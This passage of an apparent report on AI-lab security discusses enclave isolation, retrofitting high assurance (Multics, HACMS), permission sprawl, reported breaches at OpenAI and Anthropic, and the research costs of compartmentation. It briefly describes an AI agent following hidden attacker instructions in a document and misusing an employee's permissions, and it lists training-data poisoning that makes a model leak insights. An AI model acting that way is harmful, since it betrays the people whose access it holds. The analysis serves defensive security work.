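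The draft confines each enclave to one physical site and forbids direct network connections between enclaves. Anything too large for the limit must travel on encrypted disks. In a speculative example from Thiergart and colleagues, sites doing reinforcement learning exchange gradients by disk once a day. For the invented model, a daily 1-terabyte disk carries as much data as a steady connection of 93 megabits per second, more than 900 times the limit. The disk could also carry the entire model, so security would depend on the encryption and on the people who handle the disks.

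The draft lists this among its main open questions. Ordinary links between SL5 sites already pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. If experts could show that such links withstand attacks by states, the case for carrying data between sites on disks would weaken. If they could not, a lab that already trains across several sites might have to find enough power and space at one site, or change how it trains.

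### Multics and the case for rebuilding

All this assumes that a lab can add high assurance to a system it already runs. The best-known argument that it can't comes from Multics, an operating system conceived in 1965 that let many people share one large computer. Its designers made security a main goal from the start, but the US Air Force wanted stronger protection before using it for both secret and top-secret work. The manufacturer, Honeywell, at first replied that Multics was already secure enough.

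Two Air Force officers, Paul Karger and Roger Schell, tested the security of the Multics operating system by attacking it. They got in and planted a trap door, a hidden way past the protections, in a development copy at MIT. Honeywell unknowingly shipped the trap door to the Pentagon. They had made it harmless and hinted at it in their 1974 report, but nobody found it until about a year after publication. Karger and Schell concluded that patches and add-ons could not make the operating systems of the day secure. They called for a redesign around a reference monitor, a mechanism that checks every attempt by a program to reach data.

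The US Department of Defense later turned similar ideas into a rating scheme, the Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria of 1983, known as the Orange Book. Its upper classes required evidence about a system's structure as well as a list of features. *Orange Book Parts I and II* required the developer of a Division B system to supply a model of its security policy, a specification of its trusted computing base, and evidence that it contained a reference monitor. The trusted computing base is all the hardware and software that must work correctly for a protection to hold. At Class B2 and above, the developer also had to explain why nobody could bypass the monitor. If an old system's security checks are scattered through its code, its owner may be unable to give a good explanation, however many features they add.

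The history of Multics is more mixed. Karger and Schell (2002) recount in *Thirty Years Later* that Honeywell strengthened the existing system, which earned a B2 rating in 1985. Officials used the enhancements as their main worked example when they defined that class. So later additions could earn a system a high rating, at least when its designers had cared about security from the beginning.

Karger and Schell still considered the enhanced Multics safe only in fairly benign surroundings. They believed it needed restructuring around a security kernel, a core small enough for experts to verify, to resist professional attackers who plant malicious code. Honeywell, MIT and others began that work, and it was going well when the Air Force ordered it stopped in August 1976, so it is unknown whether the full retrofit would have succeeded. Karger and Schell cite a later project that placed a commercial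 operating system for the VAX computer on top of a kernel designed for Class A1, the highest security class, while keeping existing applications largely compatible. Their assessment of that project is not independent, because Karger had worked on the kernel.

Honeywell shipped its security enhancements to every Multics customer, so application developers had to make their programs work with them. Other manufacturers sold similar protections as options, and many developers never adapted their programs because they didn't know the options existed. A lab that lets each team decide when to move behind a new boundary can expect the same result.

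### A helicopter retrofitted in stages

The best evidence that high assurance can be added later is High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a program run by the US defense research agency DARPA. One of its test vehicles was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. In 2013, DARPA's red team, professional testers playing the attackers, broke into the original version and could have crashed it or sent it anywhere.

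The retrofit relied on seL4, a kernel of about 10,000 lines of code that keeps programs on the same computer apart. Its developers have mathematical proofs, checked by machine, that the code behaves as its specification says. They describe the work in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*. Boeing's engineers did most of it, in four steps, on the computer that handles the helicopter's communications and camera:

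1. They moved the existing software, unchanged, into a virtual machine on top of seL4. A virtual machine is a simulated computer inside a real one. This step added no security but made the next one possible.
2. They split the software into separate parts that could communicate only through narrow channels.
3. They rewrote the critical parts, including communications and cryptography, as small programs in a language that rules out many common errors. They left the camera software in its own virtual machine, running ordinary Linux.
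4. They analyzed how far the protection of the whole system depended on each part.

seL4's developers call this a "seismic security retrofit", after strengthening old buildings against earthquakes. According to *SMACCM*, their project page at Trustworthy Systems, the kernel was running on the helicopter's computing platform in March 2014 and flew successfully in July 2015.

The red team then received all the code and documents, access to all external communications, and full control of the camera's virtual machine, which simulated a successful attack on old software. The team could send false data from the camera but could not break into the other parts from there. In February 2017, the helicopter flew with a safety pilot aboard while under attack from rogue camera software and a virus on a USB stick plugged in during maintenance. Some subsystems failed, but the helicopter kept flying safely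 and the pilot never touched the controls.

This refutes any claim that high assurance can never be added to an existing system. It does not contradict Karger and Schell's narrower point, because the engineers put a new foundation under the software and rewrote the most important parts, rather than only adding features. CSIRO's *Starting 2017 off strong* (2017) notes that the team could redo the whole system from the ground up on a smaller drone in the same program, so the helicopter is the better test of a retrofit.

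The proofs do not cover timing channels, in which a program leaks information through how long its actions take, and only an informal argument linked them to the security of the whole aircraft. Karger and Schell warned in 1974 that testers can find weaknesses but can't prove that none remain. The red team started from the camera and a USB stick, whereas the Multics trap door was already in the protective code when the manufacturer shipped it.

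### Would it work for a training cluster?

The helicopter's engineers could leave the camera software full of flaws because flight safety did not depend on it. One small program could enforce the critical rule that only authenticated commands reach the flight computer. In a training cluster, the weights have to be accessible to the software least ready for scrutiny, a large and constantly changing collection of research code and outside libraries. Engineers can run that code in a virtual machine to protect the systems around it, but this does not protect the weights from the code, because they have to be in the same virtual machine.

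seL4's developers say that their approach pays off less when security depends on many or large trusted components, or when the arrangement of components changes while the system runs. Both are normal in a cluster, where a scheduler starts and stops jobs all day. Scale adds a further difficulty. seL4 separates programs on a single computer, but training spreads one job over thousands of computers that exchange data at very high speed. Narrow channels between them would slow the work down. Accelerators also need protective features of their own, which a lab can't add with software alone. The Orange Book is of limited help here, because its classes were written for standalone computers, as Schaefer, in *If A1 is the Answer, What was the Question?*, points out.

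The outer boundary of an enclave is a better candidate. Like the small program that guarded the helicopter's flight computer, a device that limits outbound data can be simple enough to check thoroughly, and it works whether or not the code inside is trustworthy. But it protects only large files. A 100-kilobyte description of a secret training method would pass through a limit of 100 kilobits per second in eight seconds. The device would also do nothing to stop sabotage inside the enclave, and a single exception that lets data bypass it can defeat it.

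*Retrofitting Security into a Web-Based Information System* (Bettencourt da Cruz, Rumpe and Wimmel, 2014) describes a small prototype that was built without security and protected later. The researchers found that having a working system made threats easier to identify, and that they could add a certain level of security without great overhead. Protection was much harder to add when it did not fit into a small, separable part of the program. They had planned the retrofit from the start and were not defending against a state, so the low overhead is weak evidence of what a lab would face. Protection that cannot be confined to one part is likely to be even harder to add in a cluster, where more tools depend on one another.

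A lab could make its cluster more like the helicopter by allowing only a few fixed, approved jobs near the weights, as the rule on signed code encourages. It could build a new enclave for this beside the old cluster and move jobs over one at a time. Routine training runs and finished models would probably be easiest to move, because their code changes least. Exploratory research would be harder, since much of its value comes from trying things that nobody has approved yet.

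## How access permissions accumulate and why they are hard to withdraw

A lab that moves its jobs into an enclave still has to decide who may run them. It will probably start from the permissions its staff already have, which in a company that has grown fast usually go far beyond what current work needs. Security staff call this permission sprawl. It happens because access is quick to grant and people welcome it, but removing it is slow and causes trouble.

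### How a quick favor becomes permanent

A researcher at a hypothetical lab needs some checkpoints to finish an experiment. A colleague who runs the storage system gives her access to the whole folder because neither of them knows exactly which files the job will open. The job runs, and they both forget about the access.

When an employee changes teams, she gets new access on the first day because she can't work without it, but nobody cancels her old access, partly because her former team still asks her for help. If she moves once a year, receives 20 permissions on each team and never loses any, she has 80 by her fourth team and uses 20 of them. The other 60 are standing privileges, which stay active whether or not anyone uses them.

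Group permissions give access to people who never asked for it. An administrator tired of handling requests one by one gives a whole team the permission. Everyone who later joins that team inherits it, even if the project that needed it ended before they arrived. Groups can also contain other groups, so a manager who adds a new employee to a team's mailing group may unknowingly give that person access to model checkpoints.

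Programs collect permissions too. An automated job can't rely on a person to log in every night, so engineers give it a service account (an identity for a program) or a long-lived key (a secret code that works until someone cancels it). The quickest way to set up a service account is to copy the permissions of a person whose job already runs. People then copy the key into scripts and onto laptops, and it keeps working after the engineer who created it has left.

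The newest recipients of permissions are AI agents, which plan and carry out tasks for employees, often with the employee's own access. The researcher uses only 20 of her 80 permissions, but an agent that she asks to find everything about a topic might try all 80 in a few minutes. If a document it reads contains hidden instructions from an attacker, the agent may follow them and use any of her permissions on the attacker's behalf, including the 60 she doesn't use.

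Withdrawing permissions is a thankless job. If an administrator removes 1,000 permissions that look unused and 1% turn out to matter, ten jobs fail and the administrator gets the blame. If the cleanup also prevents a theft, nobody will know. It can therefore make sense for administrators to leave old permissions alone even when the lab as a whole would gain from a cleanup. Rapid growth makes this worse, since most of the staff may be too new to explain why an old permission was granted.

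### Twelve entries, 241 people

Even a lab that wants to remove unneeded permissions may not know who can reach its weights. In a hypothetical lab, the access list for the weights store contains 11 people and one service account, which training jobs use to load the model. A reviewer reading the list would conclude that few people can reach the weights.

However, 200 researchers can submit jobs that run under the service account. Any of them can write a job that reads the weights. Another 30 engineers can't submit such jobs, but they can alter the job image, the package of software that every job starts from. Code that they add to the image will run with the service account's permissions the next time anyone starts a job. Assuming the three groups don't overlap, the number of people who can reach the weights is

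11 + 200 + 30 = 241.

A person has effective access to a system if any chain of permissions, however indirect, leads from them to it. To find who has effective access to the model weights, an engineer can draw a graph in which each person, account and machine is a point. An arrow runs from one point to another when whoever controls the first can also use or control the second. Everyone with a path of arrows to the weights store has effective access to it. The store's own access list records only the last arrow on each path.

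Suppose each person has a 1% chance per year of taking a bribe or losing control of an account, independently of the others. The chance that this happens to at least one person in a given year is about 10% among the 11 people on the list and about 91% among all 241. If 12 help desk employees can reset a researcher's password, they join the graph and the total rises to 253.

Some changes to the graph matter much more than others.

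| Change at the invented lab | People who can reach the weights alone |
|---|---|
| None | 241 |
| Remove all 11 people from the list | 230 |
| Keep the list, but require a second person to approve changes to the job image | 211 |
| Also limit jobs under the service account to the 40 researchers who need the weights | 51 |

Deleting every human name from the list removes fewer than 5% of the people with effective access. The last change helps most but takes the most work, because the lab has to create another account without access to the weights and move 160 researchers' jobs to it. A thief who reaches the weights still has to get them out, which a limit on outbound data could make very slow.

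### How much access goes unused

Most published measurements of unused permissions come from companies that sell tools for managing permissions. Palo Alto Networks reported in 2022 that 99% of the cloud identities it examined at about 200 organizations had permissions they had not used for 60 days. Microsoft reported in 2024 that people and programs had used only about 2% of the cloud permissions granted to them.

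Both firms benefit from alarming numbers, and their numbers are easy to misread. Cloud providers divide access into thousands of small actions, and a standard role may include hundreds of them, so people almost inevitably use a low percentage of the permissions they hold. Many unused permissions are harmless, such as the right to list the names of empty folders, while in the invented lab, people might use the dangerous right to alter the job image every day. The surveys are good evidence that firms grant far more access than people use, but they don't measure how many people can reach a company's most valuable data.

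Peiter Zatko ran security at Twitter until the company dismissed him in January 2022. In a complaint to US regulators that July, he alleged that about half of Twitter's employees could access live systems and user data, and that engineers tested software on those systems because Twitter had no adequate separate test environment. Twitter called his account inaccurate and said it had dismissed him for ineffective leadership and poor performance. It told CNN that engineering and product staff needed a specific business justification for such access, and that other departments had no such access.

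If Zatko was right about testing, Twitter would have had to build another place for its engineers to test their work before it could withdraw the access.

Attaullah Baig, who says he was head of security at WhatsApp, sued its parent company, Meta, in September 2025. His complaint, which CyberScoop quotes, alleges that an internal security exercise found about 1,500 engineers with unrestricted access to user data, and that they could move or steal it without detection or an audit trail. According to NDTV, he claims this may have violated a 2020 government order that carried a $5 billion penalty. If so, the penalty was not enough to make Meta withdraw the access.

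Meta says it dismissed Baig for poor performance, which he disputes, and WhatsApp has called his claims distorted. According to his lawsuit, Meta fired him less than two months after he told chief executive Mark Zuckerberg that he had gone to the Securities and Exchange Commission, Bloomberg reports in *Ousted WhatsApp Security Exec Sues Meta After Whistleblowing*. Meta argued in court that he had repeated theories the judge had already rejected and had not shown that the responsible managers knew of his reports, according to Law360's *Meta Wants Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Suit Axed For Good*.

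The judge let the retaliation claim proceed in November 2026. *Meta Must Face Ex-WhatsApp Security Head's Retaliation Suit* (Eslinger, 2026) reports that the judge found it plausible that Meta and three executives knew of or suspected Baig's reports. The ruling concerned Baig's allegations about his dismissal, so it did not settle whether 1,500 engineers had the access he described.

Zatko and Baig each had a dispute with a former employer, but both had held jobs that should have let them see who had access. In both accounts, people received access because they belonged to a large category of staff, regardless of their task. The alleged lack of an audit trail at WhatsApp would have made this harder to fix, because nobody could have told from the records which engineers actually used the data.

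### What insiders reported about OpenAI

Five people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters, in a November 2026 investigation carried in The Indian Express, that the company kept most of its code in one repository. Anyone with access could see technical details of many projects, including sensitive ones unrelated to their own work. French-Owen had already gone on the record describing one giant repository.

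The size and disorder of the code may once have protected it, because an intruder would have had trouble finding anything. AI agents can now search that much material, and they can also search a company's documents. In October 2026, prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with planting a recording device. According to a court filing, the engineer had used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel.

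The five people also told Reuters that OpenAI had kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, a service for storing code, and Slack, a workplace messaging service. Three of them said the company had not regularly reviewed the security of internal tools, including the sandboxes in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools for their own work, and the company did not always check the changes for security problems. The equivalent in the invented lab would be letting engineers alter the job image without review.

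OpenAI replied that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict controls, and that the shared repository contains only part of its code and no model weights. It also said that it had restricted access to sensitive work and now regularly reviews its internal tools. These replies suggest that the weights were better protected than the code, but they do not contradict the claim that people with access to the shared repository could read about many projects they weren't working on.

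The five sources are anonymous and describe practices at different times. OpenAI says it has changed some of these practices. The sources said some employees who raised concerns with OpenAI's leaders and board came away believing that management cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who left in April 2026, wrote publicly that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security". OpenAI said it invests heavily in security and that its recent actions show the program is working.

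### What intruders have reached

In early 2023, a hacker got into an online forum where OpenAI employees discussed their work and stole details about the design of its technology. *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024) reports that the hacker did not get into the systems where the company builds and stores its models. OpenAI told its staff and board, but it did not tell the public because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. Executives did not inform law enforcement because they believed the hacker had no link to a foreign government. The company later said it had fixed the underlying problem.

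OpenAI told Reuters that the hacker had reached only Slack channels open to the whole company. That limits the damage, but it also means every employee's account gave access to material worth stealing. Leopold Aschenbrenner, then an OpenAI researcher, had written a memo that year warning that China could infiltrate the company, and he shared it with some board members after the breach. He later wrote *Lock Down the Labs*, the source of the harsh 2024 estimate of lab security, so the memo and the essay are not independent evidence.

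In July 2026, three researchers from the security firm Hacktron AI got into ChatGPT accounts belonging to OpenAI employees. Through one account, they could read and suggest changes to files in the shared repository, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, which carries a Wall Street Journal story. People familiar with the repository said it held algorithmic secrets that make OpenAI's models faster and more efficient, but probably not the weights. The researchers proposed a harmless edit to prove they had access, but it was not accepted. They said they stopped when they realized they could reach sensitive data.

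OpenAI found "limited reads" of code changes and of information about private repositories. It responded in part by narrowing the permissions attached to sign-ins for its public discussion forum. An access list for the repository would have listed the employees with access, but not shown that their accounts could be reached through a public forum.

Infobae's *Hackearon a Anthropic en 12 horas* (2026) reports that the Hacktron researchers spent less than $3,000 on AI use and got in within 72 hours. Ekonomist's *Çalışanlar uyardı ama OpenAI hız dedi*, which summarizes a New York Times report, describes independent researchers who said they had found flaws exposing OpenAI's internal messages and source code, and that the company had at first dismissed their findings. Some of these may be the same flaws that Hacktron found, so the reports do not show how many separate weaknesses there were.

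In October 2026, the security startup Cathedral reported that it had gained access to Anthropic's meeting transcripts, salary data, job offers and Slack messages about the company's advanced models. It got in through flaws in outside business software that Anthropic uses. According to TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours*, Cathedral's AI agents took less than 12 hours, after its human researchers had tried and failed for a few days. Inc. Russia reports that Anthropic said the researchers had spent those days attacking Anthropic's own software before they turned to its suppliers' products.

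Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, but said it had not reached source code, weights or customers' conversations. Anthropic said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the national security risk and of failing to disclose everything it had done. Cathedral said it had kept its data access to a minimum.

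Cathedral sells security services to the US government, so an alarming report is good advertising. Soon afterward, OpenAI announced that it would work with the startup to test OpenAI's defenses, according to Mediafax. Alex Stamos, the security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the findings, considered them serious, and thought Anthropic could have handled its outside suppliers much better. When a company connects a supplier's program to its internal systems, it gives that program permissions, much as it would a service account, but the supplier is responsible for keeping the program secure.

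Infobae argues that each lab is now effectively two companies, one that guards its models closely and another that runs on ordinary office software. By its account, intruders got in through the office software and never came near a model. The distinction is useful but too simple, because a lab's research ideas can be in its messages and code, outside the closely guarded part, and another incident at Anthropic did involve a model.

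In April 2026, a small group gained unauthorized access to Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic was releasing only to selected companies because it could assist cyberattacks. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that the group got in on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and had used the model regularly since. Fortune (2026) attributed the access partly to a group member who worked for an outside contractor. According to The Next Web, Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's environment and had no evidence that the access extended further.

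The group could use the model but, as far as anyone has reported, did not copy its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. That would be impossible after a theft of the weights. But a list of the companies Anthropic had approved would not have named the group's members.

In these cases, outsiders reached internal information, and once a restricted model, through accounts and suppliers that the labs had given more access than was safe. None of the cases shows that an intruder could have taken a lab's weights.

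### Why the usual remedies fall short

The oldest remedy is a periodic review, in which managers confirm that each person still needs each permission. A manager with 60 employees who each have 80 permissions must check 4,800 lines. A two-hour review allows 1.5 seconds per line, and many lines will have names that only an engineer who has left could explain. Managers tend to approve everything, because a wrong removal will bring complaints. A lab can make reviews more useful by asking the owner of the data instead of the employee's manager, and by letting permissions expire unless someone renews them. But if the review covers only the weights store's list, even a careful reviewer will miss 230 of the 241 people.

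Automatic removal doesn't depend on a tired manager to review permissions. A program reads the usage logs and cancels any permission that nobody has used for, say, 90 days. This works well for forgotten accounts, but some permissions are vital even though they are rarely used. An engineer may need permission to restore a damaged checkpoint only once in two years, during an emergency. For such cases, a lab can keep an emergency way to get access that sets off an alarm whenever someone uses it, provided staff regularly test that it works.

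Logs can also make excessive access look necessary. The invented lab's service account reads the weights every day, so a program checking the logs would mark the account's permission as essential. To show that 160 researchers never need the weights, the logs would also have to record who submitted each job and which files it opened.

Roles are meant to prevent this build-up. Each employee receives a standard set of permissions for a particular job and loses it on changing jobs. But the number of roles grows quickly when a lab tries to make them precise. A lab with 12 teams, 4 levels of seniority, 5 sites and 3 classes of data has 720 possible combinations, so 2,000 employees would average fewer than three people per combination. Security specialists call this role explosion. The lab can merge roles to keep the number manageable, but a broader role gives most of its members access they don't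 need. Research makes the problem harder because people's tasks change faster than anyone can redefine their roles.

Temporary access addresses standing privilege more directly. Nobody has the permission by default, and a researcher who needs it requests access that expires automatically after a few hours. If each of the 200 researchers needs the weights for two hours a week, only two or three have access at any moment on average.

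But the requests take time. If each of 200 researchers makes three requests a day, and each request takes five minutes to consider, the lab needs 50 hours of reviewing every day. It will soon be tempted to let software approve routine requests. Then all the researchers can still get access whenever they ask, and so can a thief who controls one of their accounts. Temporary access is still useful because it creates a record and gives the lab a chance to notice a strange request. It also limits what a thief gets from an account that already has access, if the thief can't make new requests.

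For the most dangerous actions, a lab can require two people to agree. Suppose again that each of the 30 engineers who can alter the job image has an independent 1% chance per year of being corrupt or losing control of an account. The chance that at least one can be used against the lab is about 26%, compared with about 3.6% for at least two.

This calculation assumes that the second engineer checks the change. If colleagues approve each other's work without reading it, one dishonest engineer is enough. A thief who takes over the approval system may not need either engineer, so the people who run that system belong in the graph too. Two-person approval is easiest to justify for actions that are rare and easy to inspect, such as copying weights to a new location. It is much harder to apply to an exploratory experiment, because the second person would have to understand unfamiliar code well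 enough to spot a theft hidden in it.

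## How stricter secrecy changes research work

Permissions control who can open a file, but anyone who has read it can describe it to a colleague. To limit this, a lab can use compartmentation, dividing sensitive knowledge so that each person sees only the part they need. However, researchers find mistakes and get new ideas by talking to each other, so compartmentation may slow the work it protects.

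### Why an idea is harder to guard than a file

In July 2026, RAND extended its framework for protecting model weights to cover algorithmic insights, the techniques and design knowledge that make AI systems better or cheaper. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, note that from 2012 to 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. At that rate, a thief who gained two years of progress could reach the same level with an eighth of the computing power.

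A lab can keep its weights on a few servers, but an insight may be in code, a design document, a chat message and the memory of everyone who worked on it. Some of the most valuable insights are also so short that a limit on outbound data would not stop them from leaking. Experts at RAND's workshop thought that an idea like the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could leak through an overheard phone call.

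A thief can run stolen weights immediately, but a stolen research insight is of little use without chips, data and skilled engineers. A thief who has those can apply the insight to every later model.

The researchers list 44 attack vectors, 38 of them from the 2024 study of weights. The six new ones are:

- former employees who take knowledge with them
- conversations in which someone draws information out of an employee
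- surveillance from outside the premises
- surveillance from inside
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- poisoned training data that makes a model collect and leak insights

Compartmentation makes leaks less likely because fewer people know each idea, just as limiting access to the weights makes theft less likely. But one person who knows a short idea can still leak all of it, however well the lab guards its other compartments.

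### One question at five levels of secrecy

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which correspond to the same five classes of attacker as RAND's security levels for model weights. They illustrate the levels with a fictional researcher, Dr. Chen, who chooses training data. Another team has a recipe that greatly reduces the cost of training, and Dr. Chen needs to know how well it works with different data.

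| Level | How Dr. Chen gets her answer | What a thief gains by taking over her account or her team's systems |
|---|---|---|
| No protection | A colleague pastes the whole recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read | The recipe |
| ISL1 | She reads the recipe in the other team's repository | The recipe, and other teams' insights |
| ISL2 | Her manager asks the other team's leader, who sends a summary | Her team's material and the summary |
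| ISL3 | A member of the other team writes a summary without the secret details, and software logs the transfer | The same, but unusual requests to other teams set off an alarm |
| ISL4 | Two people approve the request, and her copy carries a hidden mark | The same, but a leaked copy can be traced to her |
| ISL5 | An office forwards her request to people whose names she doesn't know, and staff carry the answer over on a disk | The same, with no digital route to the other team |

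ISL2 adds little burden, and it already keeps the recipe out of Dr. Chen's account. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect ISL3 to impose noticeable constraints, though security-conscious defense contractors already work in a similar way. ISL4 and ISL5 would probably change how the whole organization operates. A lab can set different levels for its weights and its insights. If it thinks thieves are more likely to go after the weights, it could protect those against states while keeping its insights at ISL2.

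### What a research group loses

Stricter secrecy most obviously slows research down. Suppose a researcher is trying to find out why a training run failed and has to ask another team eight questions, each depending on the last answer. She would finish in two hours if each answer took 15 minutes by chat, but would need more than three weeks if each took two working days to pass through a compartment boundary. She may also ask the wrong questions, because the fault can come from the data, the training method or the hardware, and she can see only one of them.

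Compartments also reduce the number of pairs of ideas that researchers might connect by chance. A lab with 100 ideas has 4,950 possible pairs. Dividing the ideas evenly among five closed groups leaves 950 pairs within groups, a loss of about 81%. The practical loss should be smaller, because most pairs are worthless and a sensible manager would keep related ideas together, but a manager can't plan for the useful pairs that nobody expected.

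A lab's knowledge includes which experiments failed, and secrecy keeps groups from sharing it. If five closed groups each have a 40% chance of trying the same tempting but useless idea, on average two of them will try it. In an open lab, the first group to try it would warn the others. Some repetition is useful, since a second attempt sometimes shows that the first failed because of a bug.

Review gets weaker when the reviewer can't see the method. Dr. Chen can check whether a summary makes sense, but she can't rerun the experiment behind it. If the summary is wrong, her team may choose the wrong data without either team noticing. The ISL4 practice of planting slightly altered training recipes to trace leaks could make this worse. If an alteration affected results, an honest researcher would end up looking for a fault that the security team had introduced.

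Recruiting would probably suffer too. Researchers use published papers to show other employers what they can do. ISL4 adds security reviews of papers and social media, limits on foreign travel, and a requirement that staff report relationships that could expose them to pressure. ISL5 forbids remote work on insights and may require staff to live on site. It also bars people in the most sensitive compartments from working in two compartments at once. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider this restriction particularly difficult in AI because researchers often need to combine work from several areas.

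None of these examples measures how much research a real lab would lose. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts, mostly in security, including one with expertise in AI research and one in AI safety. The experts rated attacks and defenses but did not measure researchers' output. They generally agreed that the strictest rules would be expensive, but disagreed about whether the protection would be worth the expense.

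### OpenAI's tents

OpenAI began to tighten its security in 2024 and sped up after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model in January 2025, according to OODA Loop's *OpenAI clamps down on security after foreign spying threats*. The changes included "information tenting", which limits employees to projects they have specific clearance for. For example, staff working on o1, a model codenamed Strawberry, could discuss it only with colleagues who also had access to the project, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is ramping up security to prevent rivals from copying its advanced AI models*, which relays a Financial Times report.

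City AM's *OpenAI’s security crackdown signals new AI battle* reports that tenting frustrated some teams and slowed collaboration. The claim is plausible but anecdotal. OpenAI released o1, a tented project, in 2024, which shows that such projects can succeed but not whether an open one would have been faster. The tenting may also have been incomplete, since insiders described a shared code repository where staff could see many projects unrelated to their own.

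OpenAI's more recent announcements are mainly about controlling its models. An article on US Rep. Ted Lieu's website describes isolated testing environments for the company's more capable models and monitoring of risky actions by its Astra model. These measures are consistent with continued tenting, but they don't show who may now discuss which project.

### When Los Alamos stopped work

Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, is a close precedent for imposing stricter rules on scientists in the middle of their work. In early July 2004, the laboratory reported two classified computer disks missing. According to the Los Angeles Times (2004), it stopped some work in the weapons physics area and required employees who'd had access to the disks to enter under escort. Around the same time, a laser partially blinded a student who was not wearing the required eye protection.

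After an apparent security breach at Los Alamos, the laboratory's director, G. Peter Nanos, suspended all work except critical activities. About two weeks later, the Energy Secretary halted work with classified disks and other removable media at every Energy Department site, according to Physics Today's *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach* (2004).

The GAO, Congress's audit office, later examined what the suspension had cost. Its report, *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005), describes how managers sorted 384 activities by risk and restarted the safest first.

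| Risk | Activities | Example | When almost all had resumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 341 | Unclassified computer work | By mid-August 2004 |
| Moderate | 25 | Light laboratory work | Between the end of August and November 2004 |
| High | 18 | Work with nuclear materials or classified disks | Between October 2004 and February 2005 |

SecurityInfoWatch's *Government Denies $14M Costs for Los Alamos Security Shutdown* (2005) calls the shutdown a seven-month suspension but notes that many employees resumed normal duties after the first month. Some high-hazard work continued throughout and remained under special oversight until May 2005.

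The laboratory estimated the cost at $121 million. The National Nuclear Security Administration, the federal agency that oversees the laboratory, gave an upper limit of $370 million. These figures are roughly 6% and 19% of the laboratory's annual operating costs, which were about $2 billion.

The estimates differ so much because nobody had recorded how employees spent their time. In GAO's example, a unit costs $10,000 a day and spends 40% of its time on low-risk work. Once that work resumed, the laboratory would count only the other $6,000 as the daily cost of the suspension, while the federal agency would count the full $10,000 until every activity in the unit had restarted. The laboratory also left out much of its administrative cost. Including it would have raised the laboratory's total to about $155 million. Neither estimate included the later cost of fixing 3,047 less urgent safety and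 security problems the reviews had found.

Reconstructing the employees' time records from October 2004 onward would have taken more than 16,000 hours and cost about $1.6 million, and the laboratory doubted that doing so would give a better answer. An AI lab could avoid such a reconstruction by adding a code for security work to its time records before the new rules begin.

The effects on research are easier to see. An important design review for a nuclear warhead took place three months late. A project to test how to dismantle the plutonium cores of weapons started as much as 18 months late, at an estimated cost of $14 million. The laboratory sent home visiting researchers who had come to use its powerful magnets, and users lost at least 135 days of magnet time, counting each magnet separately.

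Managers told GAO that almost all programs had recovered by the end of September 2005. But some had done so by dropping less vital tests and leaving scientists less time to study the results. A program can therefore get back on schedule while checking its work less thoroughly. Some scientists used the suspension to write papers and catch up on neglected low-risk work.

There is less evidence about the effect on staff. *Los Alamos Missing Disks Never Existed*, a Slashdot post by Hal9000_sn3, quotes a press article reporting that the laboratory fired four people for security breaches, a fifth resigned under threat of dismissal, and seven received reprimands. These figures do not show how many scientists left because of the suspension or the new rules.

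In January 2005, the Energy Department concluded that the missing disks had never existed. Associated Press' *Critical Los Alamos Security Report Released* (2005) explains that someone had recorded bar codes for two disks that nobody had made, and that a separate FBI investigation supported the department's conclusion. According to Associated Press' *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*, the laboratory said it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees had not falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks existed.

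The department still found severe security weaknesses. The Los Angeles Times (2005) reported that it cut $5.1 million from the $8.7 million fee it paid the University of California to run the laboratory. A consortium that included the university took over the contract in June 2006, although GAO notes that the department had decided in 2003, before the disks affair, to open the contract to competition.

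Before late 2003, the laboratory held more than 80,000 pieces of classified removable media. If clerks made one false entry for every 10,000, the records would list eight items that did not exist. By March 2005, the laboratory had cut its holdings to about 20,000 and put them in 20 central libraries, where specialists counted them every day. Compartmentation adds many records to keep, so a lab that adopts it needs reliable inventories as well as strict rules.

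The Los Alamos case is better evidence about a sudden retrofit than about secrecy in general. Its figures measure the cost of stopping, reviewing and restarting work, not how much the new rules slowed the scientists after they returned. Safety problems were also part of the reason for the stoppage.

### Good research behind a fence

The best-known success of secret research also took place at Los Alamos. During the Second World War, General Leslie Groves, who ran the project to build the atomic bomb, kept most of its workers ignorant of anything outside their own tasks. The project built the bomb in about three years. In industry, Lockheed's Skunk Works, a secretive aircraft workshop, first flew the U-2 spy plane in August 1955, about eight months after getting approval.

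These cases show that major work does not require openness to the world. They are weaker evidence that dividing a research group internally does little harm. Robert Oppenheimer, the first director of Los Alamos, resisted strict compartmentation among its scientists and held regular meetings where they discussed the whole problem. The Skunk Works kept its teams very small. Both places were closed to outsiders, but the people inside could talk fairly freely to each other. Both also had urgent government backing, and secret projects that failed are less likely to become famous.

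The physicist Richard Feynman described a group of young technicians at wartime Los Alamos who did calculations without knowing what they were for and finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission to tell them about the bomb, they finished nine in three months, nine times the earlier rate. Feynman had also taken charge of the group, and the technicians had invented better methods, so his story doesn't isolate the effect of secrecy. It does suggest that secrecy can slow work, because people who don't know the purpose of a task have less chance to improve it.

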